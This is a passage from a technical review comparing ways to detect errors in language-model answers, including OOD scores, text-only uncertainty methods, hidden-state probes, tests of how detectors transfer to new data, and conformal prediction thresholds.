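The studies also counted different things. Names of people and films are closer to the knowledge a question requires than arbitrary token sequences are. The claim check, which contributed more than the entity check, tests the model's answer rather than how familiar the question is. Similarly, the counts in the RedPajama study were most informative on CoQA when they came from the answer.

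When Min and colleagues grouped questions by how often their entities appeared in the corpus, every method did worse on rare entities than on more common ones. But the competing methods got worse again on entities that appeared more than 1,000 times. The researchers suggest that the model was overconfident about well-known names, so methods that relied on its internal signals failed to trigger a search. Accuracy may therefore not rise steadily with familiarity.

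### Unusual features, low confidence and unfamiliar inputs

Both corpus studies needed the training data, whereas most OOD detectors rely on hidden states or confidence. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about an input's label from uncertainty about where the input came from. They also argue that distances between hidden states can't establish where it came from. These distances show only whether the model represents the input unusually, and an unfamiliar input can have ordinary hidden states.

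Researchers trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The classifier's features for cats and dogs overlapped, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. Applying another formula to the same features could not fix this, because the features didn't contain the difference between cats and dogs.

Even when the features differ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, a detector may give that difference too little weight. Li and colleagues kept only the directions in feature space that worked best for detecting one unfamiliar dataset, and the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 0.10 on average. But the best directions for one dataset could make detection worse on another, and a developer seldom knows what kind of unfamiliar input to expect.

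They make a similar objection to Bayesian methods. With unlimited familiar data, only one set of weights would remain plausible, so there would be no disagreement between models. Epistemic uncertainty measured by that disagreement would be zero for every input, including unfamiliar ones.

Even a perfect model of the familiar data can be worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs than an inaccurate one. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and unfamiliar inputs come from the same distribution shifted to mean 2. A detector that uses the exact familiar distribution flags numbers far from 0 in either direction, and its AUROC is 0.855. A detector that wrongly places the familiar mean at an enormous negative number flags the largest numbers, and its AUROC is 0.921. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, this is the best possible result, because the larger a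 number is, the more likely it is to be unfamiliar.

Most of Li and colleagues' evidence comes from image classifiers, some with only two or three classes. A language model learns to predict text of every kind, so it is more likely to represent differences that don't matter for a particular task. This may be why even simple distances detected far shifts almost perfectly with the LLaMA models in the previous section. Treating every unfamiliar input as a likely error can still do harm, though. When Li and colleagues trained an image classifier to give uncertain predictions for a broad set of unrelated pictures, it became better at detecting most new kinds of object, but its accuracy on altered versions of familiar pictures fell by more than 10 percent.

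### Reusing OOD scores to detect errors

If confidence-based OOD scores measure doubt about the label, they might be better at finding errors than at finding unfamiliar inputs. In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) tested this with two scores from image classification, NCI and fDBD. They treated the generation of each token as a classification in which every token in the vocabulary is a class.

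Let z be the final hidden state, w_c the row of the output matrix for token c, b_c a constant that some models add to the token's score, and ĉ the token with the highest score. NCI (short for "Neural Collapse-inspired") measures how strongly the hidden state points towards the top token:

NCI = w_ĉ·(z − μ) / ‖z − μ‖,

where μ is the mean hidden state over the training data. fDBD, a "fast decision-boundary-based detector", estimates how far the hidden state would have to move before another token took first place. For an alternative token c, the distance is

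D(c) = |(w_ĉ − w_c)·z + b_ĉ − b_c| / ‖w_ĉ − w_c‖.

The score divides this distance by ‖z − μ‖ and averages the result over the k most probable alternatives. The researchers then average each of the two scores over all tokens in the response, and a low value suggests an error.

Suppose z = (3, 4), μ = (0, 0) and there are no added constants. The top token has the row (1, 2) and a score of 3 + 8 = 11, and ‖z‖ is 5, so NCI is 11/5 = 2.2. A close competitor with the row (2, 1) has a score of 10. Its distance is 1/√2 = 0.71, or 0.14 after division by 5. An implausible token with the row (−2, 0) has a score of −6 and a distance of 17/√13 = 4.71, or 0.94 after division. With k = 1, fDBD is 0.14, which correctly shows that the choice was close. With k = 2, it rises to 0.54. Including many implausible tokens can therefore hide a close choice, so the researchers usually limit k to 100 or 1,000.

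The training mean μ is a problem even with a public corpus, because nobody can easily average hidden states over trillions of tokens. Liu and colleagues replace it with the point where the scores of all tokens vary least. If W is the output matrix, b contains the constants and P subtracts the average from a list of numbers, this point is

z* = −(WᵀPW)⁺ WᵀPb,

where ⁺ denotes a pseudo-inverse, a form of matrix inverse that always exists. Llama 3.2 has no added constants, so b is zero and the formula gives the origin. Every token has a score of zero there, which makes them all equally probable. On CSQA, a set of common-sense questions, NCI had an AUROC of 0.661 with this substitute and 0.628 with a mean computed from the dataset's own training questions. Perplexity had 0.632.

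These are the results on reasoning tasks. GSM8K and AQuA contain mathematical problems, and the figures are AUROCs for detecting wrong answers.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B: CSQA / GSM8K / AQuA | Qwen2.5 7B: CSQA / GSM8K / AQuA |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.632 / 0.696 / 0.729 | 0.619 / 0.715 / 0.717 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.606 / 0.644 / 0.647 | 0.591 / 0.668 / 0.696 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.642 / 0.743 / 0.660 | 0.602 / 0.762 / 0.709 |
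| NCI | 0.661 / 0.763 / 0.744 | 0.716 / 0.758 / 0.782 |
| fDBD | 0.692 / 0.764 / 0.762 | 0.725 / 0.772 / 0.782 |

fDBD did best or tied for best in every column, and it needs only one response. It added less than a millisecond to the 32 milliseconds that the Llama model took to write each token. The comparison is somewhat unfair to semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT, which had only three samples per question. The researchers also chose k for each task using questions with known answers. They acknowledge that the advantage can shrink on datasets such as TriviaQA, where answers are only a few tokens long.

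These results don't show that unfamiliar inputs lead to wrong answers. With μ at the origin, NCI for Llama is the top token's score divided by the length of the hidden state, and fDBD depends only on the gaps between token scores and the geometry of the output matrix. Neither compares the input with any training text. In practice, both are confidence scores that came from OOD research, so their success is compatible with Li and colleagues' criticism.

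### When it helps to combine the two kinds of score

A score that does compare inputs with training data can still provide information that confidence doesn't. Ren and colleagues tested this with their BBC summariser and translation model. Crowd workers rated summaries of 100 texts from each of four sources (BBC, CNN/DailyMail, Reddit and chat conversations) from 1 to 5, and the translations were scored with an automatic measure.

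The researchers combined perplexity with relative Mahalanobis distance by adding their percentile ranks. An output at the 30th percentile for perplexity and the 90th for distance gets a combined score of 120. The table gives Kendall's τ, which measures how well each score ranked the outputs by quality. Ties aside, τ is the share of output pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect ranking.

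| Score | Summaries: BBC only | Summaries: all sources | Translations: familiar source | Translations: all sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 | 0.309 | 0.286 |
| Relative distance of output | 0.053 | 0.385 | 0.086 | 0.170 |
| Both combined | 0.250 | 0.415 | 0.323 | 0.356 |

Among BBC articles, the distance was almost unrelated to summary quality, and adding it to perplexity didn't help. Across all four sources, the distance predicted quality better than perplexity did, and combining the two worked best. Much of this improvement probably comes from telling the sources apart, since the summariser did worse on chats and Reddit stories than on news. Perplexity also became less reliable on unfamiliar text, with a τ of only 0.068 on chat conversations alone.

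A developer whose users all send the same kind of text may therefore gain little from an OOD score. The score is more useful when inputs come from several sources and the model handles some of them much worse than others. When the researchers used the combined score to choose which summaries to withhold, they dropped Reddit stories and chats first and kept nearly all the BBC and CNN/DailyMail summaries until they had withheld about 30 percent of the total. In translation, they dropped verses of the Koran, Reddit comments and film subtitles early, and the legal texts, which the model translated especially well, were among the last they dropped.

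## Do methods that need the weights detect errors better?

Methods that go beyond the text use either token probabilities or hidden states, and only hidden states require access to the weights. A fair test of either compares methods on the same answers from the same model, with the same rule for judging correctness.

Few comparisons meet this standard for hidden states. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, point out that benchmarks of uncertainty methods such as LM-Polygraph (2025) mostly compare scores computed from outputs. These benchmarks don't measure how much hidden states add to a detector that already combines several of those scores.

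### Text against token probabilities

Ou and colleagues tested their 21 methods on trivia questions (TriviaQA), school mathematics (GSM8K) and short Python programs (HumanEval). They ran Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and used DeepSeek-V3 through its online service. None of the 21 methods reads hidden states, so the study only shows whether methods that use token probabilities detect errors better than methods that use only the generated text.

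Deg and EigV, which need only text, had the best average rank across the Qwen3 and Llama models. The table shows AUROCs for the larger model in each family, in the order trivia / mathematics / programs. BSDetector is a text-only score that combines agreement between samples with the model's assessment of its own answer.

| Method | Qwen3 4B, direct answer | Qwen3 4B, reasoning first | Llama 3.2 3B, direct answer | Llama 3.2 3B, reasoning first |
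|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.847 / 0.610 / 0.475 | 0.654 / 0.664 / 0.424 | 0.597 / 0.583 / 0.430 | 0.604 / 0.703 / 0.523 |
| P(True) | 0.858 / 0.640 / 0.636 | 0.695 / 0.715 / 0.547 | 0.487 / 0.632 / 0.530 | 0.493 / 0.435 / 0.481 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.753 / 0.511 / 0.471 | 0.862 / 0.735 / 0.411 | 0.814 / 0.604 / 0.551 | 0.827 / 0.693 / 0.411 |
| Deg (text only) | 0.757 / 0.518 / 0.483 | 0.882 / 0.872 / 0.449 | 0.836 / 0.671 / 0.614 | 0.856 / 0.822 / 0.601 |
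| BSDetector (text only) | 0.760 / 0.372 / 0.757 | 0.773 / 0.930 / 0.453 | 0.528 / 0.514 / 0.474 | 0.529 / 0.890 / 0.516 |

The ranking depends heavily on the model. When Qwen3 4B answered trivia questions directly, sequence probability and P(True) both beat Deg by about 0.10. With Llama 3.2 3B, Deg beat both by more than 0.20. On trivia, Llama's P(True) judgements were no better than guessing.

The ranking also changes when the model reasons before answering. On trivia with Qwen3 4B, Deg rose from 0.757 to 0.882 while sequence probability fell from 0.847 to 0.654. In the overall ranking, semantic entropy rose six places and sequence probability fell ten. Sequence probability likely does worse because the probability of the whole response depends mostly on how the reasoning is worded.

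The table's closest thing to a matched test compares semantic entropy with Deg. Both methods compare sampled answers, but this version of semantic entropy also uses the answers' probabilities. Deg did better in all twelve cases, though sometimes only slightly. The probabilities gave semantic entropy no visible advantage, but they may still have helped, because the two formulas also differ in other ways.

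Results on programs are less reliable because HumanEval has only 164 problems, and most of its AUROCs have a margin of error of about 0.05. On DeepSeek-V3, where the researchers could run only seven text-only methods, BSDetector scored higher than Deg on mathematics (0.810 to 0.685) and trivia (0.582 to 0.573).

In one of the table's comparisons, Ou and colleagues probably scored P(True) on a different and more accurate set of answers than Deg. When Qwen3 4B answered the mathematics questions directly, Deg ranked its answers almost at random. The average accuracy over all levels of withholding was 4.5 percent, so the model must have been right about that often. For P(True), the same average was 38 percent, but even a perfect ranking couldn't raise it above 20 percent for a model that is right 4.5 percent of the time.

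### How well text-only methods can do

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, compared 24 text-only methods on Qwen3 4B, Qwen3 30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5 mini. They used 500 questions from each dataset and drew five samples for the methods that need them. The table shows average AUROCs over three sets of open-ended questions: TriviaQA, HotpotQA (which requires combining several facts) and CoQA.

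| Method | Responses per question | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal hedges | 1 | 0.698 |
| One stated confidence, after reasoning | 1 | 0.722 |
| Confidence divided among several answers | 1 | 0.771 |
| Semantic entropy | 6 | 0.761 |
| Deg | 6 | 0.782 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 6 | 0.783 |
| Confidence divided among several answers, averaged over samples | 5 | 0.825 |

The third method prompts the model to list several possible answers, add "None of the above", and give them all probabilities that sum to one. A model might give "Vienna" 0.62, "Budapest" 0.18, "Prague" 0.05 and "None of the above" 0.15. With a single response, this method did nearly as well as Deg did with six. Wang and Zhang suggest that listing alternatives makes the model compare them, and that the last option lets it assign probability to every listed answer being wrong.

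The best method in the table repeats this prompt five times, groups the answers by meaning, averages the confidence within each group and selects the group with the highest average. It therefore scores the answers it selects, while Deg, SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy all score one shared set. The two sets of answers had similar accuracy, at 70.5 and 69.6 percent, but part of the difference in AUROC could come from the different answers.

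More elaborate methods did not always help. When several copies of a model discussed a question, a mistaken majority could sway the copies that disagreed. The best of the elaborate methods combined different kinds of evidence.

Ou and colleagues probably computed Ecc, another score from the paper that introduced Deg and EigV, with the wrong sign. When Qwen3 4B reasoned before answering trivia questions, Ecc had an AUROC of 0.190 in their comparison, so it ranked most pairs the wrong way round. Reversing the score would give 0.810, which is close to the average of 0.772 that Wang and Zhang found for Ecc.

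All the methods Wang and Zhang tested were text-only, so their study does not show how much better a method that uses token probabilities or hidden states would have done on the same answers.

### What hidden states add to the output

A probe with a high AUROC adds little to a detector based on token probabilities if both flag the same errors. Li and colleagues therefore built the strongest detector they could from prompts and outputs, then measured how much adding hidden states improved it.

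The experiments used Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on two cybersecurity tasks. In the open recall task, the model reads the name and description of an attack technique or software weakness and gives its identifier in a public catalogue. An answer counts as an error if it contains an identifier that doesn't exist. The other task has about 1,750 multiple-choice questions, and each model got nearly a fifth of them wrong.

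The method, called stacking, works as follows:

1. Split the questions into five parts, keeping all answers to the same prompt together. Use four parts for training and one for testing, and rotate until every part has served as the test set.
2. Train a separate logistic regression on each of five kinds of evidence: the identifier or letter chosen, the answer's form (such as its length), its text, the prompt, and a group of generation signals that includes token probabilities and agreement between samples.
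3. Train another logistic regression to combine the five scores. It learns from scores for answers that the first classifiers did not train on, so it doesn't overrate a classifier that has memorised its examples.
4. Train a probe on the hidden state from a layer 70 percent of the way through the model, and repeat the third step with six scores.

The gain is the AUROC with six scores minus the AUROC with five. Everything else stays the same, including the questions, the splits and the five original scores.

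| Task and model | Output only | Hidden states only | Both | Gain (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open recall, Qwen | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.0016 (0.0006 to 0.0028) |
| Open recall, Llama | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.0040 (0.0014 to 0.0075) |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 (0.019 to 0.039) |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 (0.045 to 0.075) |
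| Multiple choice, Llama, with its full response in the baseline | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 (0.026 to 0.052) |

The last row is the fairer test for Llama. The original baseline used only the text of the chosen option, but Llama usually also wrote an explanation, and its median response was 886 characters long. Including the explanation improved the baseline and reduced Llama's gain by about a third. Qwen usually wrote only a letter, so the same change barely affected its gain, which became 0.028.

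In open recall, a probe with a high AUROC can add very little. Li and colleagues tried a better probe, which reads Qwen's hidden states for a sentence about whether an identifier exists. It raised AUROC from 0.944 to 0.978, but the gain over the output baseline rose only from 0.0016 to 0.0043.

Part of the reason is that the baseline's AUROC was already 0.989, so even a flawless detector could add only 0.011. The two tasks look much more alike when each gain is measured as a share of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. On open recall, the original probes closed about 14 percent of that gap for both models. On multiple choice, with full responses in the baseline, they closed 16 percent for Qwen and 17 percent for Llama.

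Repetition also explains much of the high baseline on open recall. A classifier given only the identifiers in Qwen's answers had an AUROC of 0.983, probably because the same invented identifiers appeared under different prompts and it could memorise them. The researchers planned a test on unseen identifiers, but could not split the answers properly because 99 percent of them were linked through shared prompts or identifiers. In a modified version of the task, where they divided the identifiers into five blocks and labelled each block separately, the baseline fell to 0.809 and the gain rose to 0.029.

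A weak baseline can make hidden states look far more useful than they are. When Li and colleagues removed token probabilities and the other generation signals, the baseline score for Qwen on multiple choice fell from 0.820 to 0.568. The gain from hidden states rose from 0.029 to 0.257, even though the complete detector's score fell from 0.849 to 0.825. Earlier studies that compare a probe with perplexity or semantic entropy alone may overstate its added value for the same reason. For example, Obeso and colleagues' linear probe beat both by 0.16 on long factual responses, but nobody knows how much of that lead would remain against a combined baseline.

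Combining all five kinds of output evidence did not always give the best baseline. On multiple choice with Qwen, the generation signals alone had an AUROC of 0.826, compared with 0.820 for all five. Hidden states raised AUROC by 0.023 when measured against the generation signals alone.

These gains could be larger or smaller in other settings. The study covers two fairly small models in one technical field, both run in compressed 8-bit form. The baseline did not include semantic entropy or SelfCheckGPT, and adding them might have reduced the gains. The main probes were simple and used one fixed layer, so a better probe might have produced larger gains. A neural network similar to SAPLMA gained only 0.0045 on multiple choice, with a confidence interval that included zero, but many of its training runs had not converged.

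The labels for open recall are also narrow, because the study counts any real identifier as correct, even one for the wrong weakness. The result therefore concerns invented identifiers, not wrong answers in general.

### What each method costs

The strongest argument for hidden states in this study may be that they require less computation. On multiple choice, the probe alone slightly outperformed the whole output baseline for both models, using one response per question instead of six. The table compares typical computing requirements, with sampling figures from Wang and Zhang's set-up and probe figures from Li and colleagues' multiple-choice task.

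| Method | Access needed | Responses per question | Extra work per question | Labelled answers for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | Token probabilities | 1 | Almost none | None |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | 1 | One short pass through the model | None |
| Confidence divided among several answers | Text | 1 | A slightly longer response | None |
| The same, averaged over samples | Text | 5 | Grouping the answers by meaning | None |
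| Deg | Text | 6 | 20 comparisons by a small language model | None |
| Linear probe | Hidden states | 1 | A few thousand multiplications | About 1,400 |
| Output baseline plus probe | Hidden states, token probabilities and text | 6 | Seven small classifiers | About 1,400 |

Deg compares each of the ten pairs of samples in both directions, and these 20 comparisons take little compute next to generating the six responses. Ou and colleagues put Deg in their middle category for compute, along with other methods that call a model several times.

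A probe requires someone to collect and label about 1,400 answers in advance, and perhaps to do it again for another model or task. That is reasonable for a company that runs one model on millions of similar questions. Someone with a few varied questions and no labeled answers would probably do better with a text-only method.

Extra responses can also bring only small gains, and with five or six responses, how they are used matters more than how many there are. In Wang and Zhang's tests, going from one response with divided confidence to six responses with Deg raised the average AUROC by 0.01, while repeating the divided-confidence prompt five times raised it by 0.054.

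### How grading, length and metrics affect the ranking

Every AUROC depends on labels that mark each answer right or wrong, and mistakes in those labels can favour one method over another. Suppose a model gives 50 short answers and 50 long ones, and gets 40 of each right. A grading program accepts every correct short answer but rejects half of the correct long ones, because their wording differs more from the reference. It therefore labels 10 short answers and 30 long ones as wrong.

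An uncertainty score that only rates long answers as less certain is useless with the true labels, where its AUROC is 0.5. With the faulty labels, 30 of the 40 "wrong" answers are long and 40 of the 60 "right" ones are short. The score rates a random "wrong" answer as less certain than a random "right" one with probability 0.75 × 0.667 = 0.50 and ties with probability 0.417, so its AUROC is 0.50 + 0.417/2 = 0.71. The faulty labels could similarly inflate the AUROC of a real score such as sequence probability, which tends to fall as answers get longer.

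Wang and Zhang reduced this risk by having GPT-5.1 judge the open-ended answers against a reference, which allows for differences in wording. A judge model can still make mistakes, and those mistakes may also depend on an answer's length or style. Multiple-choice questions avoid most of this problem because a program only has to compare letters, but they test a narrower skill than writing an answer.

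The choice of metric also matters. Wang and Zhang asked GPT-5 mini to state its confidence after reasoning about CoQA questions. Averaging over five samples improved the ranking of answers, raising the AUROC from 0.682 to 0.727, but worsened calibration, raising the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.010 to 0.108. The model was right about 95 percent of the time, and a few stray answers among the samples pulled its average confidence too low. The improvement in ranking is uncertain because the 500 questions include only about 25 errors.

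Ou and colleagues' overall ranking averages seven metrics, three of which measure calibration. Rescaling can often fix poor calibration, so these three may be weak evidence of which method detects errors best. Two of the other metrics are the average accuracy and the average error rate as a system withholds more answers. They add up to almost exactly 1 for each method, so the ranking counts nearly the same information twice.

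A score that ranks answers well can still be inconsistent across related questions. The year a bridge opened determines the decade, so a model's confidence about the decade should be at least as high as its confidence about the year. The C1 study (2026) tested the coherence of confidence scores and found that the estimator that ranked answers best still gave lower confidence to a logically easier question 31 percent of the time.

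## Do the detectors work on data they were not built on?

Most of the probes described so far were trained and mainly tested on different parts of the same dataset. In use, a detector rarely gets questions so similar to its training data. Developers can measure the model's error rate directly on familiar questions, so they need a detector most for questions unlike those they have already checked. These are usually unlike the detector's training data too, so its scores may be least reliable on them.

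### Shortcuts in a benchmark

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined detectors on RAGTruth, a collection of 17,790 responses from six models. Human annotators had marked statements that the source text in the prompt did not support. The three tasks are answering questions from short passages, summarising news, and describing a business from JSON data.

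ReDeEP, one of the detectors, combines how much attention a model pays to the source text with how strongly its feed-forward layers change its predictions. On Llama 2 7B's responses, ReDeEP had an AUROC of 0.732 over all three tasks together, but within single tasks its AUROC was 0.636 on questions, 0.577 on summaries and 0.395 on business descriptions.

The overall figure is higher because the tasks have very different error rates. The paper's figures imply that 123 of the 150 business descriptions in the test set contained a hallucination, compared with 52 of 150 answers and 51 of 150 summaries. Dubanowska and colleagues therefore tried a rule that flags every business description and nothing else. It catches 123 of the 226 hallucinated responses (54 percent) and wrongly flags 27 of the other 224 (12 percent), so its AUROC is

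0.5 + (0.544 − 0.121) / 2 = 0.712.

This rule does not use the response, yet it performs nearly as well as ReDeEP and matches the published RAGTruth scores of SAPLMA (0.704) and semantic entropy probes (0.714).

A probe could easily learn the same shortcut. When the researchers trained a linear probe to recognise the JSON prompts from Llama's hidden states, it had an AUROC of 1.0. The detectors' weaker results within single tasks suggest that they used the format, though the probe's score doesn't prove it. The shortcut doesn't explain every good result on RAGTruth. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), averaging over tasks instead of pooling them lowered a probe's AUROC only from 0.894 to 0.859.

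Other datasets have cruder flaws. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detectors and found that four of its six datasets put both a correct and a false answer in the prompt. On one of these, HaluEval, a baseline that only compared the wording of the two answers had an AUROC of 0.98. On HaluBench, which doesn't have this flaw, two supervised probes reached about 0.91, but they had trained on other HaluBench examples. On RAGTruth, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57, far below the 0.859 in *Grounding Probes*, possibly in part because *PARALLAX* used only 400 RAGTruth responses for training and 100 for testing.

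### From one dataset to another

Dubanowska and colleagues then tested the detectors on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Llama 2 7B answered the questions, and a larger Llama model judged the answers. The table shows the detectors' AUROCs.

| Detector | RAGTruth, all tasks | RAGTruth, single tasks | SQuAD, after training or tuning on RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.795 | 0.64 to 0.69 | 0.514 |
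| Random forest on hidden states | 0.699 | 0.52 to 0.68 | 0.503 |
| Probe on sparse autoencoder features | 0.711 | 0.62 to 0.71 | 0.485 |
| SAPLMA | 0.749 | 0.55 to 0.60 | 0.552 |
| ReDeEP | 0.732 | 0.40 to 0.64 | 0.516 |

On SQuAD, every detector performed close to chance. The drop is less dramatic when measured from the second column, which is a fairer baseline than the first. Several detectors already had little signal there.

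ReDeEP has no trained classifier, but its settings still need tuning on a dataset. Dolly is another set of responses that rely on a source text. With Llama 3 8B, ReDeEP's AUROC on Dolly was 0.622 with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.501 with settings tuned on RAGTruth.

Other researchers found similar failures. Mrykhin and Malykh trained linear probes for Gemma 3 12B on two of three datasets (trivia, medical exams and school mathematics) and tested them on the third, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.57. Their own method, which adds trained vectors to the input, reached 0.625 on trivia but only 0.527 and 0.516 on the other two. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) reports that detectors built on individual neurons sometimes did worse than chance in a new domain and concludes that each domain needs its own labels.

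### Three numbers instead of thousands

Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a more hopeful account in *From Signals to Transfer*. They trained linear probes on 19 kinds of input from five models, keeping the questions, labels and training procedure the same. Their seven datasets come in three formats: short factual questions, yes-or-no questions and multiple choice.

The inputs included plain hidden states and the "lookback ratio", the share of attention that goes to the prompt rather than to text the model has already written. Another input, "internal variance", reduces a whole answer to three numbers. Two measure how much the hidden states differ from layer to layer, and the third is the average token entropy. One of the layer measures, the circular variance, scales each layer's hidden state to length 1, averages the results and subtracts the length of the average from 1. It is 0 if all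 the hidden states point the same way, and 1 − 0.707 = 0.293 for two at right angles.

The first column of AUROCs averages over all five models, while the other two are for Qwen3 8B alone.

| Input to the probe | Same dataset | Another dataset, same format | Another format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, averaged over tokens and layers | 0.828 | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Final hidden state of the last token | 0.819 | 0.792 | 0.603 |
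| Lookback ratio | 0.824 | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Ten highest token probabilities | 0.753 | 0.639 | 0.588 |
| Internal variance | 0.756 | 0.760 | 0.746 |

Probes using more complex inputs did no better than probes using hidden states alone on data similar to their training data. When the question format changed, the hidden-state probes lost most of their advantage, but the performance of probes using internal variance barely fell. One explanation is that a probe with thousands of weights can learn what a wrong multiple-choice answer looks like, while a probe with three weights can learn little of that detail. Replacing the linear probes with small neural networks generally made transfer worse, which fits this explanation.

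Srey and colleagues conclude that compressed features are more robust, but these results support that mainly for internal variance. The lookback ratio and the top token probabilities are also much smaller than a set of hidden states, but did worse than hidden states across formats. On Gemma 3 12B, the ranking of the features changed substantially, and no single feature dominated.

Probes with very small inputs can also give misleading results. One of the layer measures had an AUROC of 0.529 on familiar data and 0.661 across formats, but Srey and colleagues warn against concluding that the unfamiliar format helped. A probe given a single number mostly learns whether high values go with right or wrong answers, and it learns the wrong direction from some training sets.

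### Open-ended writing

The same researchers trained probes on about 7,000 answers from all seven datasets and applied them to a much less familiar task, in which three models wrote about people, books, cities, inventions and other subjects. One language model split the texts into individual claims, and another judged whether each claim was true. These are the average AUROCs over eight subject areas.

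| Method | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark-trained probe, final hidden state | 0.577 | 0.587 | 0.551 |
| Benchmark-trained probe, internal variance | 0.681 | 0.591 | 0.660 |
| Benchmark-trained probe, top token probabilities from every layer | 0.687 | 0.606 | 0.609 |
| Probe trained on 256 claims from biographies, final hidden state | 0.620 | 0.594 | 0.562 |
| Token entropy, no training | 0.682 | 0.606 | 0.662 |
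| Semantic entropy, no training | 0.668 | 0.626 | 0.634 |

The better benchmark-trained probes keep some signal on a new task without needing labels from it. But token entropy, which needs no labels at all, does about as well or better. Entropy is one of the three numbers in internal variance, so it may account for most of the signal that probe keeps. A hidden-state detector can do much worse outside the kind of data it was trained on. For Qwen, the probe trained on biographies had an AUROC of 0.78 on biographies from the same collection, but averaged 0.62 elsewhere.

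### How far the two studies conflict

When the format changes, raw hidden states give similar results in the two studies. Srey and colleagues report 0.60 and Dubanowska and colleagues report 0.51, both too low to be of much use.

Studies disagree about whether probes transfer between similar datasets. Dubanowska and colleagues report that a linear probe trained on RAGTruth's question-answering task had an AUROC of 0.509 on SQuAD, close to chance, even though both datasets ask questions about a supplied passage. In Srey and colleagues' study, hidden-state probes kept an AUROC of about 0.79 on a new dataset in the same format.

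Several differences in set-up could explain this. Srey and colleagues' short questions mostly test facts from memory, and a model's hidden states may represent an unfamiliar name similarly in each dataset. RAGTruth labels each statement by whether a source supports it, so a true statement can count as a hallucination. Human annotators made these labels, while a language model made SQuAD's, so the definition of an error may have changed along with the questions. Srey and colleagues labelled all their short factual questions by the same procedure. Dubanowska and colleagues also had less signal to begin with, and did not test anything as compact as internal variance. Nobody has yet run both sets of probes on both sets of data, so it isn't clear which difference matters most.

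Labelling new data may be easier for a developer than finding a probe that transfers. Srey and colleagues found that 128 to 256 labelled answers were enough for satisfactory results on a familiar dataset, and that adding more brought modest gains.

### Thresholds and error rates

Even a detector that still ranks answers well on a new dataset may need a new threshold. For example, a detector might catch 80 percent of wrong answers and wrongly flag 10 percent of right ones on every dataset. If 93 percent of the answers in a dataset are wrong, 99 percent of the detector's warnings are correct, but if only 2.5 percent are wrong, just 17 percent of its warnings are correct.

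Those two error rates come from *HalluScan* (2026), which compared scientific questions with common-sense ones. It chose thresholds to maximise F1, a measure that combines the share of warnings that are correct with the share of errors caught. Thresholds chosen on domains with many errors gave an F1 of 0.82 to 0.85 on other such domains but 0.06 on the common-sense questions. Flagging every common-sense answer would have given 0.05. The 0.06 therefore mostly reflects how rare the errors were, and is poor evidence that the scores had stopped working.

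### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction chooses a threshold in a way that comes with a guarantee. For multiple-choice questions, it returns a set of options that should contain the right one at least, say, 80 percent of the time. Researchers call this percentage coverage, which here has nothing to do with how many questions a system answers. The usual version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

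1. Collect n calibration questions with known answers.
2. Give each question the score 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the right option. A high score means that the model did badly.
3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and α is the acceptable rate of misses.
4. For a new question, keep every option whose own score, 1 minus its probability, is no higher than the threshold.

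Suppose nine calibration questions have scores of 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.31, 0.44, 0.62 and 0.85. For 80 percent coverage, k = 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth-lowest score, 0.62, and the set includes every option with a probability of at least 0.38. If a model gives four options probabilities of 0.50, 0.40, 0.07 and 0.03, the set contains the first two. If the probabilities are 0.55, 0.25, 0.17 and 0.03, it contains only the first.

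The guarantee requires examples to be exchangeable, which *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026) defines as having a joint distribution that stays the same in any order, as it does for independent draws from one source. The new question's score is then equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among the ten scores. The set contains the right option whenever that rank is first through eighth, which happens 8 times in 10. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but a poor model will produce larger sets.

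If no scores tie, coverage is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), as *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) notes, so with a large calibration set it is almost exactly the target. But the guarantee is only an average over questions. If there were equally many easy and hard questions, a method could meet an 80 percent target by covering all the easy ones and 60 percent of the hard ones. A developer also can't drop the calibration questions that the model got wrong without losing the guarantee, because the remaining ones would no longer be exchangeable with new questions.

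Suppose the new questions come from a harder subject, and ten typical ones have the scores 0.10, 0.25, 0.40, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70, 0.75, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. Only five are at or below 0.62, so coverage falls to 50 percent. The argument for 80 percent no longer applies because high ranks have become more likely than low ones.

### Repairing the guarantee

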